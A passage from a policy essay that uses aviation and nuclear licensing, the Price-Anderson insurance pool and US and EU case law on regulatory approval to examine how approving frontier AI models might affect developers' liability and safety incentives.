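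The FAA faced hearings, investigations and 14 recommendations from the inspector general, but no criminal charge. Whether victims can sue an aviation regulator is a separate legal question. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems, gave the FAA a larger role in choosing the company employees who act on its behalf, and introduced penalties for pressuring them. Delegation continued, and in September 2025 the FAA again let Boeing's staff issue airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX aircraft, a power it had taken back in 2019. The inspector general still lists two recommendations as open, including one to update the rule on changed designs to properly address new technology.

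### What aviation offers AI

In August 2024, *Certified Safe* called the FAA's process "remarkably successful" because US commercial aviation had suffered only two deaths since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. That figure is weak evidence about certification, because it also depended on pilots, controllers and airlines, and it left out the 346 people who died abroad in an aircraft model the FAA had approved. In January 2025, a collision between an airliner and an army helicopter near Washington killed 67 people, but it doesn't show that the FAA certifies aircraft badly, since the failure lay in how the two aircraft came to share the same airspace.

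The 737 MAX case is most relevant to AI when a developer presents a new model as a modest update. Boeing's description of MCAS helped the company avoid closer review, and an AI developer could likewise describe a new tool or longer reasoning time as a small change. A regulator would need to decide for itself which changes matter. It would also need direct access to test records, so that it could learn of alarming results without relying on one employee's willingness to report them.

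Some delegation in AI seems likely, because developers employ most of the people who understand their models. The FAA's experience suggests that employees who do delegated work need protection from their managers and a duty to report to the regulator. In aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but does not certify aircraft, so its staff have no past approvals to defend. An AI regulator could easily copy this separation of approval from investigation.

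Aviation's long record is harder to reproduce. Engineers have studied crashes for a century and know a great deal about how metal, engines and pilots fail, yet they badly misjudged how quickly pilots would react to unfamiliar software. AI evaluators must predict the behavior of many kinds of users, including some who intend harm, with only a few years of incidents to learn from.

### Nuclear reactors

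An NRC licence covers a particular reactor, operator and site. The applicant submits a safety analysis of the design, possible accidents, local hazards such as earthquakes, and emergency plans. It can apply first for a construction permit and later for an operating licence, or seek both in a combined licence. NRC staff question the applicant, do some of their own calculations and publish a safety evaluation.

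The companies behind two new reactors at Vogtle applied for a licence in March 2008 and received it in February 2012. The first reactor entered service in July 2023, so licensing took about four years of a project that lasted more than fifteen. Construction problems accounted for much of the remaining time.

Congress and the President have since tried to make licensing faster. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 cut the hourly fees for advanced reactor developers by more than half. It also required the NRC to finish its technical review of certain reactors at or next to existing nuclear sites within 18 months and reach a decision within 25. An executive order of May 2025 required a decision within 18 months on any new reactor and set November 2026 as the deadline for final rules to carry out the changes. In December 2025 the NRC's staff finished their safety review of a new type of reactor in Wyoming,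 about 18 months after accepting the application.

That result shows a regulator can review applications faster when it has orders, staff and a well-prepared applicant. It doesn't yet show whether faster reviews are as careful as slower ones, because the reactor has no operating record. The reforms have also raised doubts about the NRC's independence, particularly after President Trump dismissed one of its commissioners in June 2025.

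Inspectors work permanently at each nuclear plant, but they can still miss a danger. In 2001 the NRC's staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio so that workers could look for cracks in the reactor. The operator objected, and the NRC let the plant run for several more weeks. After it shut down, workers found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure.

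The NRC's inspector general concluded that concern about the operator's costs had strongly influenced the delay at Davis-Besse, and that staff seemed to want absolute proof of a problem before acting. The NRC expects an applicant to prove that a plant is safe before it will grant a licence, but its staff behaved as though they now had to prove that Davis-Besse was dangerous. The FAA had a similar difficulty after the Lion Air crash, and an AI regulator might too once hospitals and businesses depended on a model it had approved.

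Licensing can also lead companies to complete paperwork without thinking much about danger. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) cite research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Companies met their formal obligations but left serious hazards unaddressed.

### How Price-Anderson pays for an accident

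Nuclear power has the most elaborate compensation system. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because companies would not build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would not cover the full risk. In 2024, Congress extended the system to the end of 2065.

Each site with large reactors must carry $500 million of private insurance. If claims exceed that amount, every operator in the country contributes to a shared pool, up to $158 million for each of its reactors, plus a surcharge of up to 5%. With about 95 reactors taking part, the maximum is:

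$500 million + (95 × $158.026 million × 1.05) ≈ $16.3 billion

An operator does not have to pay more than about $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so victims of a large accident might have to wait for some of the money. The table shows how much each layer would cover for claims of different sizes.

| Total claims | Site's insurer pays | Shared pool pays | Share per reactor | Left for Congress to consider |
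|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $300 million | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| $2 billion | $500 million | $1.5 billion | About $16 million | Nothing |
| $10 billion | $500 million | $9.5 billion | $100 million, over about five years | Nothing |
| $50 billion | $500 million | About $15.8 billion | About $166 million | About $33.7 billion |

The industry is not liable for damages above the cap. Congress has promised to consider further compensation, but victims cannot be sure how much they would get or when. In return, they have some advantages over ordinary claimants. The insurance covers whichever company is legally responsible, so victims know that money is available before they work out whether the operator or a supplier was to blame. After a serious enough accident, operators also give up several defences, including that they were not at fault.

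No accident has tested the system near its limit. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, whereas Japan's government has put the total cost of Fukushima at more than ¥20 trillion, well over $100 billion. Kierans and colleagues point out that a cap on liability does not limit the harm an accident can do.

Kierans and colleagues suggest that a similar liability cap could persuade AI developers to adopt strict safety practices voluntarily, with a federal body certifying them. Price-Anderson is poor evidence for the voluntary part of that proposal, because a company cannot lawfully run a reactor without a licence. Their other use of the nuclear example is stronger. They note that nuclear operators remain liable for harm by third parties if the operator's security was inadequate, and they would hold AI developers responsible for misuse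 in the same way, so a developer that let criminals steal its model's weights would be liable for the harm the criminals caused.

The shared pool would be harder to copy. It spreads the cost over about 95 reactors. Because every operator pays for another's accident, each has a reason to care about standards across the industry. If the five leading US developers had to provide the same $15.8 billion, each would owe over $3 billion. They might also have losses at the same time, because an attack that works on one model often works on others.

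Nuclear plants are also easier to insure than AI models because they occupy physical sites. An insurer can inspect a reactor, and investigators can usually trace a release of radiation to its source. An AI model can run in many places at once, and investigators may never learn which model a criminal used.

A shortage of past accidents need not prevent lawmakers from setting up insurance. In 1957 insurers had almost no commercial reactor accidents to study and offered only $60 million of cover, so the government agreed to pay up to $500 million more. It later replaced most of that guarantee with the operators' pool. Lawmakers could start AI insurance in the same way, but taxpayers would bear much of the cost of a disaster until insurers or developers could carry more of the risk.

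## How does approval change what a developer owes after harm?

The FDA approved both Vioxx and the balloon catheter that burst in Charles Riegel's artery in 1996. Merck paid billions of dollars to settle with Vioxx patients, but Riegel and his wife lost their suit without a trial, and the Supreme Court upheld that result in *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008). The two approvals had different effects because the clause Congress wrote to restrict lawsuits over medical devices does not cover drugs.

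A legislature that required approval for frontier models would face the same choice. If the statute did not specify how approval affects liability, judges would have to decide. Congress could also help victims instead of developers. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

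### One cyberattack under five rules

Suppose a regulator approves a model after a full review. Six months later, criminals get around its safeguards and use it to find a flaw in software that hundreds of hospitals run. The attack causes $2 billion in losses: $200 million for patient deaths and injuries, $300 million for ruined equipment and erased records, and $1.5 billion in income lost by hospitals whose equipment was not damaged. Nobody can find the criminals, so the victims sue the developer, arguing that its safeguards were too weak.

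To isolate the effect of approval, assume for now that the victims can prove the attackers needed this model and that the law lets them claim every kind of loss. Assume also that they would have a 50% chance of persuading a jury that had never heard of the approval. All the percentages in the table are invented. The last column multiplies the chance of winning by the most the victims could recover.

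| Effect of approval | What happens in court | Most the victims could recover | Chance of winning | Average value of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | The jury ignores the approval | $2 billion | 50% | $1 billion |
| Evidence of reasonable care | The jury weighs the approval with everything else | $2 billion | 35% | $700 million |
| Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care | The developer wins unless the victims disprove it | $2 billion | 15% | $300 million |
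| Complete bar | The judge dismisses the claim | Nothing | None | Nothing |
| Liability capped at $500 million | The victims must still prove fault | $500 million | 50% | $250 million |
| The same cap, with no need to prove fault | The developer pays up to the cap | $500 million | 100% | $500 million |

With these numbers, victims would do better under a cap than under a presumption, as long as the law also spared them from proving fault, as Price-Anderson can after a serious nuclear accident. They would be sure to recover a quarter of their losses instead of having a small chance of recovering everything.

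Pennsylvania comes close to treating approval as irrelevant in strict liability claims over defective design, where the jury judges the product rather than the manufacturer's conduct. In *Sullivan v. Werner* (2023), the state's highest court upheld a judge's refusal to let a scaffold manufacturer tell the jury that its product met government and industry standards.

Most US courts treat compliance as relevant but not conclusive. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute that judges often follow, lets a jury consider a product's compliance with safety rules but still find the product defective. Under the usual rule in negligence, a company that did everything the regulator required may still have been careless if a reasonable company would have done more.

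Courts take the same approach to industry custom. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 decision about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Tugboats commonly went without one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. The hospitals could likewise argue that a cheap safeguard, which the regulator had not asked for, would have stopped the attack. A jury would probably give a regulator's detailed findings more weight than the habits of other companies. But the findings might carry very little weight if officials had tested the model for help with biological weapons and never for help with cyberattacks.

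Texas law, for example, generally presumes that a manufacturer is not liable for a product's design if the federal government approved the product before sale, after fully considering its risks and benefits. A plaintiff can rebut this presumption by proving that the approval procedure was inadequate to protect the public, or that the manufacturer withheld or misrepresented important information. The hospitals would therefore have to challenge the regulator's methods as well as the developer's safeguards, perhaps by calling experts to testify that the testers had too little time.

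A complete bar on claims usually comes from federal preemption, though a state can create one, as Michigan did for approved drugs. A cap on liability needs a statute because someone has to set the amount.

### Why some federal approvals block lawsuits

The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 bar states from imposing safety requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. A court judgment can count as a state requirement, because it rests on a legal duty to make the device differently. The Supreme Court has therefore had to decide which FDA decisions create a federal requirement that a judgment could contradict.

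Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery after her pacemaker failed in 1990, and her doctor blamed a wire made by Medtronic. The FDA had cleared the wire in less than two months as "substantially equivalent" to devices on the market before the 1976 law. The agency's letter warned Medtronic that clearance did "not in any way denote official FDA approval of your device". In *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let Lohr sue because the FDA had compared the wire with older products without formally reviewing its safety.

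Riegel's catheter, by contrast, had received full premarket approval. The FDA had found reasonable assurance that it was safe and effective, and Medtronic needed permission to make any change that affected the device's safety. Eight of the nine justices held that this approval imposed federal requirements, which barred the Riegels' claims about the catheter's design and label.

The FDA also puts far more work into full approval than into a review for similarity. In *Riegel* the Supreme Court gave an average of 1,200 hours for each application for full approval, while the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, had earlier put the average similarity review at no more than 20 hours. But the outcome in both cases depended on whether the FDA had judged the device safe and then required the company to keep to the approved design, not on the length of the review.

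Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority in *Riegel*, argued that a jury sees the person a device injured but not the patients it helped. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg replied in dissent that Congress had passed the 1976 law after a contraceptive device, the Dalkon Shield, injured many women. Congress had created no federal compensation for such patients, so she doubted it meant to take away their claims under state law. Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with her about the history but voted with the majority because he thought the clause reached further than Congress had foreseen. Legislators who copied the clause into an AI statute could therefore block claims they meant to preserve.

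The court reached the opposite result for a drug in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine lost her forearm after a clinic injected her with an anti-nausea drug by a risky method, and she argued that the label should have warned against it more strongly. The FDA had approved the label, but the law on drugs had no preemption clause like the one for devices. FDA rules also let the company strengthen a warning without waiting for permission, so it could have obeyed both federal law and a state duty to warn. The court said federal law would block such a claim if there were clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected the stronger warning.

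If the developer in the invented case could tighten safeguards at any time under its approval, it would be in a similar position to Wyeth and could hardly argue that federal law had prevented it from blocking the attack. Its argument would be stronger if it needed permission for every change. Regulators have a good safety reason to let developers repair models quickly, but doing so would also make it easier for victims to sue.

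### The Roundup ruling of 2026

In June 2026 the Supreme Court extended the reasoning in *Riegel* to pesticides. John Durnell had used the weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because Monsanto, Roundup's maker, had not put a cancer warning on the label. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had repeatedly concluded that glyphosate, the active ingredient, was unlikely to cause cancer and had approved the label without a warning.

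The Supreme Court overturned the award by seven votes to two in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026). Federal pesticide law, in almost the same words as the law on devices, forbids states to impose labelling requirements that differ from federal ones. Monsanto had to use the EPA-approved label and could not add a cancer warning without the agency's agreement. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that Durnell's claim would punish the company for doing what the government required.

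The ruling protects a company only on matters the agency has decided. The majority distinguished an earlier case, *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), in which farmers complained that a pesticide had damaged their crops. The EPA had not reviewed whether that product worked, so its approval of the label did not block the farmers' claims. *Durnell* was also limited to warnings on labels, and states can still ban a pesticide.

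Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, read the same statute differently and concluded that the EPA's approval could not settle whether a label was adequate. Under the statute, a pesticide's registration is "prima facie evidence" of compliance, meaning evidence that is enough unless someone disproves it, but it is no defence to an offence under the Act. Jackson pointed out that the EPA had fined Monsanto over a Roundup product whose approved label didn't warn that the container could leak. The majority replied that the provision on registration concerned enforcement by the EPA, not state lawsuits, and that the government had told the court it does not penalise companies for using an approved label.

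The majority therefore read the statute as a complete bar, while the dissent read it as closer to a presumption. Most lower courts had taken the dissent's view. The EPA first approved Roundup's label in 1974, so the company had sold an approved product for more than 50 years before it learned how much the approval protected it in court.

An AI statute with the same clause could reduce the hospital victims' recovery from $2 billion to nothing, if the regulator had examined this kind of attack and prescribed the safeguards. They could still sue if the developer had broken the terms of its approval, for example by quietly replacing the approved filter with a cheaper one that blocked fewer attacks. In both device cases, the Supreme Court accepted that states can award damages for violations of federal rules.

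Even a clear preemption clause may not settle whether federal approval overrides state law. Justice Clarence Thomas joined the majority in *Durnell* but wrote separately to question whether an agency's decision can override state law, as an Act of Congress can. No other justice joined his opinion. If the court later accepted his view, Congress might have to write the protection for approved models into the statute in much more detail.

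### Selling to the government and the SAFETY Act

A supplier can also gain protection when the government chooses a product's design. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) arose from a Marine helicopter crash off Virginia. The co-pilot, David Boyle, drowned, and his father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the water pressure. The Supreme Court recognised a defence for military contractors by five votes to four. The defence applies if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment matched them, and the supplier warned the government about any dangers it knew of and the government did not.

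The court reasoned that officials sometimes accept a risk for good military reasons, and that contractors held liable for those decisions would pass the cost back to taxpayers. This reasoning applies only if officials actually made the decision. Lower courts have refused the defence where the government approved a contractor's design without substantive review.

The developer in the hospital case could not easily rely on *Boyle*, because it designed its model for the public, and the regulator only checked the result. It would have a better argument if the Defense Department had ordered a special version with certain safeguards removed, and that version had caused the harm.

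Congress created a second route for security products in the SAFETY Act of 2002. After the September 2001 attacks, companies worried that lawsuits would ruin them if their products failed to stop another attack. The Department of Homeland Security can "designate" an anti-terrorism technology, which rules out punitive damages and limits the seller's liability to an amount of insurance that the department sets. If the department also "certifies" the technology, after checking that it is safe and works as intended, courts presume that the seller has the government contractor defence, even if the customer was private. To overcome that presumption, victims must show that the seller committed fraud or wilful misconduct in giving information to the department.

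The Act applies only if the secretary of homeland security finds that an event was an act of terrorism, and it protects technology used to defend against that event or respond to it. In the hospital case, it might protect a security company whose product failed to keep the intruders out, but not the developer whose model the intruders used. If the department had designated the security product and required the company to carry $100 million of insurance, the victims could recover at most that amount from the company, even if the product's failure had contributed to the entire $2 billion loss.

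Courts have had little chance to test these protections. After a gunman in its Las Vegas hotel fired on a concert in 2017, MGM Resorts invoked the Act because a certified company had provided security at the event. MGM settled with the victims before a court decided whether the Act applied.

### Approval and compliance in Europe

US courts have not settled whether an AI system is a "product". In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI, but other judges need not follow her ruling. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly counts software as a product, whether users download it or access it online. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

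Liability under the directive is strict, so an injured person need only show that the product was defective and caused the harm. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges must consider the relevant safety rules, including those on cybersecurity, as well as any recall or similar action by a regulator.

The court presumes that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm in question, but it does not presume that a compliant product is free of defects. Compliance is a defence only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect. A developer that chose its own safeguards and had them approved could rarely use this defence, because nothing in the law would have stopped it from choosing stronger ones. The defence might succeed if the regulator had ordered the developer to use a particular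 filter and that filter had created the weakness the attackers exploited.

The directive has no overall cap on damages, but only individuals can claim under it, mainly for death, injury and damage to private property or data. If the hospital attack happened in Europe, the patients could seek their $200 million, but the hospitals would need another legal basis for the remaining $1.8 billion. Kierans and colleagues note that the EU abandoned a separate directive on AI liability in early 2025, so the hospitals' claims would depend mostly on national law.

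In August 2025 the EU Court of Justice considered whether official approval could excuse a manufacturer under national law. In Case C-666/23, buyers of diesel cars in Germany sought compensation because software reduced the cars' pollution controls at certain outside temperatures. German law allowed their claim only if the manufacturer was at fault. The manufacturer argued that it had made an unavoidable mistake about the law because the authorities had granted the cars type approval.

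The court held that type approval alone could not free a manufacturer from liability for an unlawful device. It also allowed national courts to deduct the benefit a buyer got from using the car and to cap compensation at 15% of the purchase price, provided that the compensation was still adequate.

This ruling would help the hospital victims most if the approved model had broken a legal requirement that officials overlooked, because the victims could argue that a regulator's mistake does not make an unlawful product lawful. It would help them less if the model had met every rule but the rules were too weak. The case also concerned what buyers lost by paying for unlawful cars, not injuries or a criminal's misuse of a product.

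### When officials agree informally

Suppose the attack took place during a limited preview like the one for GPT-5.6, which officials requested but did not order. The developer would have no clear defence based on government approval, even if an injured hospital assumed that the government had approved the model.

The developer could not rely on preemption the way Medtronic and Monsanto did, because no statute required the government's agreement or limited lawsuits afterwards. Officials also issued no public finding that the model was safe. The letter in *Lohr* at least recorded what the FDA had decided, and the Supreme Court still found it too weak to block a claim. A request to release a model slowly also falls short of the precise specifications that *Boyle* requires.

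The developer could still offer the episode as evidence of reasonable care. A jury might find the developer's cooperation with government testers persuasive, but the developer could struggle to prove what the testers concluded. The government can withhold classified material from a court, and federal agencies often restrict what their staff may say in private lawsuits.

Even a written decision may not address the risk that led to the harm. If a US customer had used Fable 5 to attack a hospital, the Commerce Department's evaluation of "diversion risks" would show little about whether the safeguards were adequate. The company would be in much the same position as the pesticide maker in *Bates*, whose approved label included claims that the EPA had never checked.

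### Information withheld from the regulator

Now suppose the regulator formally approved the model, but the developer had found three ways around its safeguards and reported only two. The criminals used the third. If approval counted only as evidence, the victims could tell the jury that officials approved the model without the most important test result. In Texas, they could use the same fact to rebut the presumption. Under *Boyle*, the developer would lose the contractor defence because it failed to warn the government.

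Drug companies face a similar condition. In *Merck v. Albrecht* (2019), the Supreme Court said that a company claiming the FDA would have rejected a stronger warning must show that it fully informed the agency of the reasons for the warning, and that the agency told the company it would not approve the warning.

But some defences survive even when a company withholds information. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), patients claimed that a company had misled the FDA to get bone screws onto the market. The Supreme Court held that federal law barred the claim because punishing fraud against the FDA was the agency's own job. An AI statute that completely barred claims might therefore protect a developer that had deceived the regulator, at least until officials acted. Congress could prevent this by stating that a developer loses its protection if it conceals a material test result.

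The statute would also need to cover what the developer learns later. In the invented case, six months passed between the approval and the attack. If an outside researcher told the developer about the weakness in the fourth month, the regulator would be relying on outdated information about the model, even if the original application had been honest and complete. Pesticide law requires companies to report new information about unreasonable harmful effects and imposes civil and criminal penalties on those that fail to do so. The majority in *Durnell* relied on that duty when it rejected the argument that new dangers would go unaddressed. However, those penalties do not compensate people who have already been harmed.

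### Proving that the model caused the loss

So far the victims have not had to prove that the attackers needed this particular model, but in a real case the developer might admit that its safeguards were poor and still win on this point. The usual test for causation requires the victims to show that the harm would probably not have happened without the developer's fault. If the attackers could have found the same flaw with a rival's model, stronger safeguards on this one might not have prevented the harm.

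The victims would also have trouble getting evidence. If the criminals used the developer's website, its records might show their prompts and the model's answers, and a court could order the developer to hand over those records. If the criminals instead downloaded the weights and ran the model on their own computers, the developer would have no such records. Investigators would have to find those computers or infer which model had produced the code.

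The developer would then argue that the criminals' decision to attack broke the link between its carelessness and the harm. US courts often accept this argument when a crime was unforeseeable. They are less likely to accept it when the risk of that crime was the reason for taking care, as when a company fails to lock up explosives and a thief uses them. A formal review could weaken the developer's argument. If its application had discussed attacks on hospitals, it could not credibly claim that nobody had foreseen one, even though the same application would help show that it took care.

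European victims would have some advantages. Under the directive, a court can presume a defect, or the link between the defect and the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely. A third party's contribution to the damage also does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. But the patients would still have to persuade the court that the weak safeguards made the model defective. They might find it easier to sue the company that made the hospitals' software, since the attackers exploited a flaw in it.

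The type of loss could matter as much as the effect of approval. Many US courts do not allow negligence or product liability claims for purely financial losses, so the victims might be unable to recover the $1.5 billion in lost income. That would leave $500 million, even if approval were irrelevant, and less if the court decided that erased records were not damaged property. Some states also divide responsibility among everyone at fault, including criminals who cannot be found. If a jury in such a state assigned 10% of the fault to the developer and each party owed only its own share, the victims would recover 10% of the remaining $500 million, or $50 million of their $2 billion in losses.

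## Does protecting approved products from lawsuits make them less safe?

The prospect of paying damages can make a company more careful. A law that protected approved models from lawsuits would weaken that motive, so developers might spend less on safety. But if the regulator already requires more safety than the threat of lawsuits would produce, immunity could lower costs without making models more dangerous. Economists have studied this question for vaccines, drugs and medical devices.

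### Why liability alone can be too weak

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares liability and regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for all the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

Liability often makes better use of what developers know and costs less to run than regulation. A developer usually knows more than any official about its own model and what each safeguard would cost. Courts act only after an accident, whereas a regulator must review every model, including the safe ones. But regulation has advantages too, because a company cannot pay more than it owns and may never face a claim if nobody can tell which model a criminal used.

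Suppose a precaution costs $300 million and cuts the chance of a $100 billion loss from 2% to 1%. It reduces expected harm by 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion, so it is well worth taking. But a developer with $10 billion in assets can lose at most $10 billion, so the precaution reduces its expected payments by only 1% of that, or $100 million. On financial grounds alone, the developer would not take the precaution.

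The table shows how much the precaution would save developers of different sizes. A developer has a financial reason to take it only if it would save more than $300 million.

| Most the developer could pay | Saving if victims are certain to win | Saving if victims have a 50% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $100 million | $50 million |
| $30 billion | $300 million | $150 million |
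| $60 billion | $600 million | $300 million |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $500 million |

Some technology companies own far more than $10 billion, but an AI developer's value might collapse after a disaster, when victims would need the money. Compulsory insurance would help because an insurer could charge a careful developer less. But even a policy as large as the whole US nuclear compensation system, about $16.3 billion, would make the precaution worth only $163 million to the insurer and developer together.

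A regulator can solve this problem by making the precaution a condition of approval. The developer must then spend the $300 million or keep the model off the market, regardless of its assets. Shavell concludes that the law should directly constrain activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment, and leave more ordinary risks mainly to liability.

### What a regulator leaves out

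A regulator can require only the precautions it knows about. Suppose that after approval, one of the developer's engineers realises that a $5 million monitoring system would cut the chance of a $2 billion attack on hospitals from 4% to 2%. That would reduce expected harm by $40 million. If the victims had a 50% chance of winning the full amount in court, the developer's expected payments would fall by $20 million, four times the cost of the system. If approval blocked all claims, the developer might still install the system to protect its reputation or please the regulator, but doing so would save it nothing in damages.

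In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell finds that neither liability nor regulation alone reduces risk by the right amount, because the regulator doesn't know enough and companies expect to escape some of the damages. He concludes that using both is generally better than relying on one.

The two examples suggest that immunity would reduce safety most where losses are serious but the developer can afford to pay for them. Even without immunity, lawsuits gave the developer too little reason to prevent the $100 billion disaster, so prevention depended mostly on the regulator. The developer could pay for the $2 billion attack, so the threat of lawsuits could have led it to prevent the attack by using a monitoring system that the regulator had never heard of and so could not have required.

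### The case for immunity

Philipson, Sun and Goldman (2009), in *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA*, make the main economic argument for immunity. In their model, a company chooses how safe to make a drug by weighing the extra production cost against the damages it would avoid. The FDA sets a minimum, so the drug is as safe as the company would have chosen to make it or as safe as the FDA requires, whichever is higher.

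Suppose an AI model's safety depended only on how many hours testers spent trying to defeat its safeguards. If the threat of lawsuits would lead the developer to do 1,000 hours of testing and the regulator required 3,000, the developer would do 3,000 with or without immunity, and lawsuits would only raise the model's price. But if the threat of lawsuits would lead the developer to do 5,000 hours, immunity could let it stop at 3,000.

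The answer therefore depends on whether the regulator's standard is the stricter one. Philipson and colleagues think the FDA's usually is, partly because drug companies seldom run more trials than the agency demands. In that case, they argue, liability works like a tax that keeps some patients from getting the drug. Philipson and Sun had earlier used a model of the drug market to estimate how much consumers would gain from immunity for activities that the FDA regulates well. Their estimates ranged from 4% to 66% of sales, depending on how much of the cost of making a drug came from liability. This range is too wide to show whether the gain would be large.

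The tax argument also depends on a product's users bearing its risks and learning about them from the regulator's approval. A frontier model can harm people who don't use it, such as patients in a hospital attacked with the model's help. Including the cost of attacks in the model's price would make its users pay towards that harm, which is useful even when the regulator's standard is strict.

Supporters also fear that lawsuits will drive useful products off the market. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, by Galasso and Luo, studies a sudden, large increase in the risk of lawsuits against US companies that supplied plastics for medical implants. Large suppliers such as DuPont stopped selling to implant makers because they earned little from those sales compared with what they might owe in lawsuits. Innovation in implants fell sharply, although the suppliers patented as many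 new plastics as before. An AI developer might similarly refuse to serve a small hospital if one lawsuit could cost more than years of fees.

Another worry is that juries in fifty states can apply different standards to the same product, and that jurors who know an accident happened may overestimate how foreseeable it was. Judges may also treat new products too harshly. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) cites an experiment in which judges preferred older products with familiar hazards to new ones with uncertain risks, even when the new ones were safer on average. This bias would be a serious problem in a system that judged frontier models, because almost all their hazards are new.

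### Vaccines and the compensation fund

In the early 1980s, parents increasingly sued the makers of DTP, a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough), claiming that the pertussis part had damaged their children's nervous systems. In 1975 a dose of DTP cost 76 cents, two cents more than DT, the same vaccine without the pertussis part. By 1986 that gap had grown to nearly 96% of DTP's price. Congress feared that manufacturers would stop making vaccines, so it created a compensation programme, which began in October 1988. A tax on each dose funds the programme, and families must apply to it before they can sue.

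Philipson and colleagues found that the inflation-adjusted price of DTP, excluding that tax, fell by 34% between 1988 and 1995. The prices of four other heavily litigated vaccines, against measles, mumps and rubella, fell by 22% to 31%. The prices of two vaccines that had attracted few lawsuits stayed level or rose, which makes it more likely that the change in liability caused the falls.

The evidence on safety is much weaker. Philipson and colleagues used reports of harmful reactions from 1990 to 2006 to compare five childhood vaccines introduced before the programme with eight introduced after it. The older vaccines averaged 15.4 reports per 100,000 doses and the newer ones 9.28, but the difference was not statistically significant. Anyone can submit a report, and nobody checks whether the vaccine caused the reaction. The researchers also had no count of doses given, so they estimated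 it from the number of children of the recommended age.

These figures can be misleading. Philipson and colleagues describe DTaP as a safer version of DTP, the vaccine it replaced, yet DTaP had almost twice as many reports per 100,000 doses (8.43 against 4.35). The rate for DTP is probably too low, because the estimate of doses seems to include children from years after DTaP had replaced it. The study found no sign that immunity made vaccines less safe, but with such figures it could easily have missed one.

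Vaccine makers' protection also differs from the immunity that some device makers have, because it came with a fund to compensate victims. By 2009 the programme had paid about $2.4 billion on 2,355 successful claims, or roughly $1 million each. Before it existed, the average payment was about $420,000 in 2008 dollars. The injuries may have differed, but there is no sign in these figures that successful claimants did worse under the programme. A law that protected AI developers without creating a fund would be cheaper for them and much harder on victims.

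### Medical devices after *Riegel*

The 2008 ruling in *Riegel* barred many claims over devices with full FDA approval. *Responses to Liability Immunization* (Gentry and McMichael, 2020) found that approvals then rose in high-risk product categories relative to low-risk ones, apparently because manufacturers responded to the protection by bringing more high-risk devices to market. A high-risk device, such as a pacemaker, may save many lives, so the increase does not by itself mean that patients were worse off.

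Gentry and McMichael also found that doctors changed how they treated patients in a way consistent with liability shifting from manufacturers to doctors. If a law protected AI developers, injured people might likewise sue the businesses that use the models, such as hospitals, which can check a model's medical advice but cannot retrain the model.

Galasso and Luo followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. Their paper has not been peer reviewed. In a year without active litigation, a company had about a 37% chance of applying to the FDA with a new product in a category that led to mass lawsuits at some point. During the lawsuits, which lasted about seven years on average, that chance fell by about 40%, to roughly 22%. For other companies that made the same type of device, the chance fell by about half as much. Applications recovered around the second year after the lawsuits ended,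 and the companies did not cut back in other product categories.

After *Riegel*, lawsuits over fully approved devices fell compared with lawsuits over high-risk devices that went through the FDA's quicker review. This supports the claim that immunity removes an obstacle to new products. But the study found signs that lawsuits make devices safer. Deaths and injuries made up a smaller share of reported problems for devices introduced during or after litigation than for those introduced before it. Companies were also more likely to patent safety improvements while the lawsuits continued.

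Galasso and Luo could not calculate the rate of injury, because they did not know how often doctors used each device. A device launched during a scandal might produce fewer reports because fewer patients received it. They also did not test whether fully approved devices became more dangerous after *Riegel*.

The vaccine and device studies reach different conclusions about safety, and neither measured injuries per use well enough to settle the question. Their findings on supply are more consistent, as immunity seems to bring lower prices or more products. However, Galasso and Luo cite two earlier studies that associate liability with more innovation. In one, companies patented fewer new devices in states that had reduced doctors' liability, perhaps because doctors there had less reason to demand safer equipment.

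*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) studies the opposite change: the FDA relaxed its review of some types of device, but manufacturers remained liable. Serious reported harms did not increase overall, and they fell where liability was higher. Rogers thinks liability and product standards may have partly replaced review. The finding does not support a law that would weaken both review and liability.

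### Michigan's immunity for approved drugs

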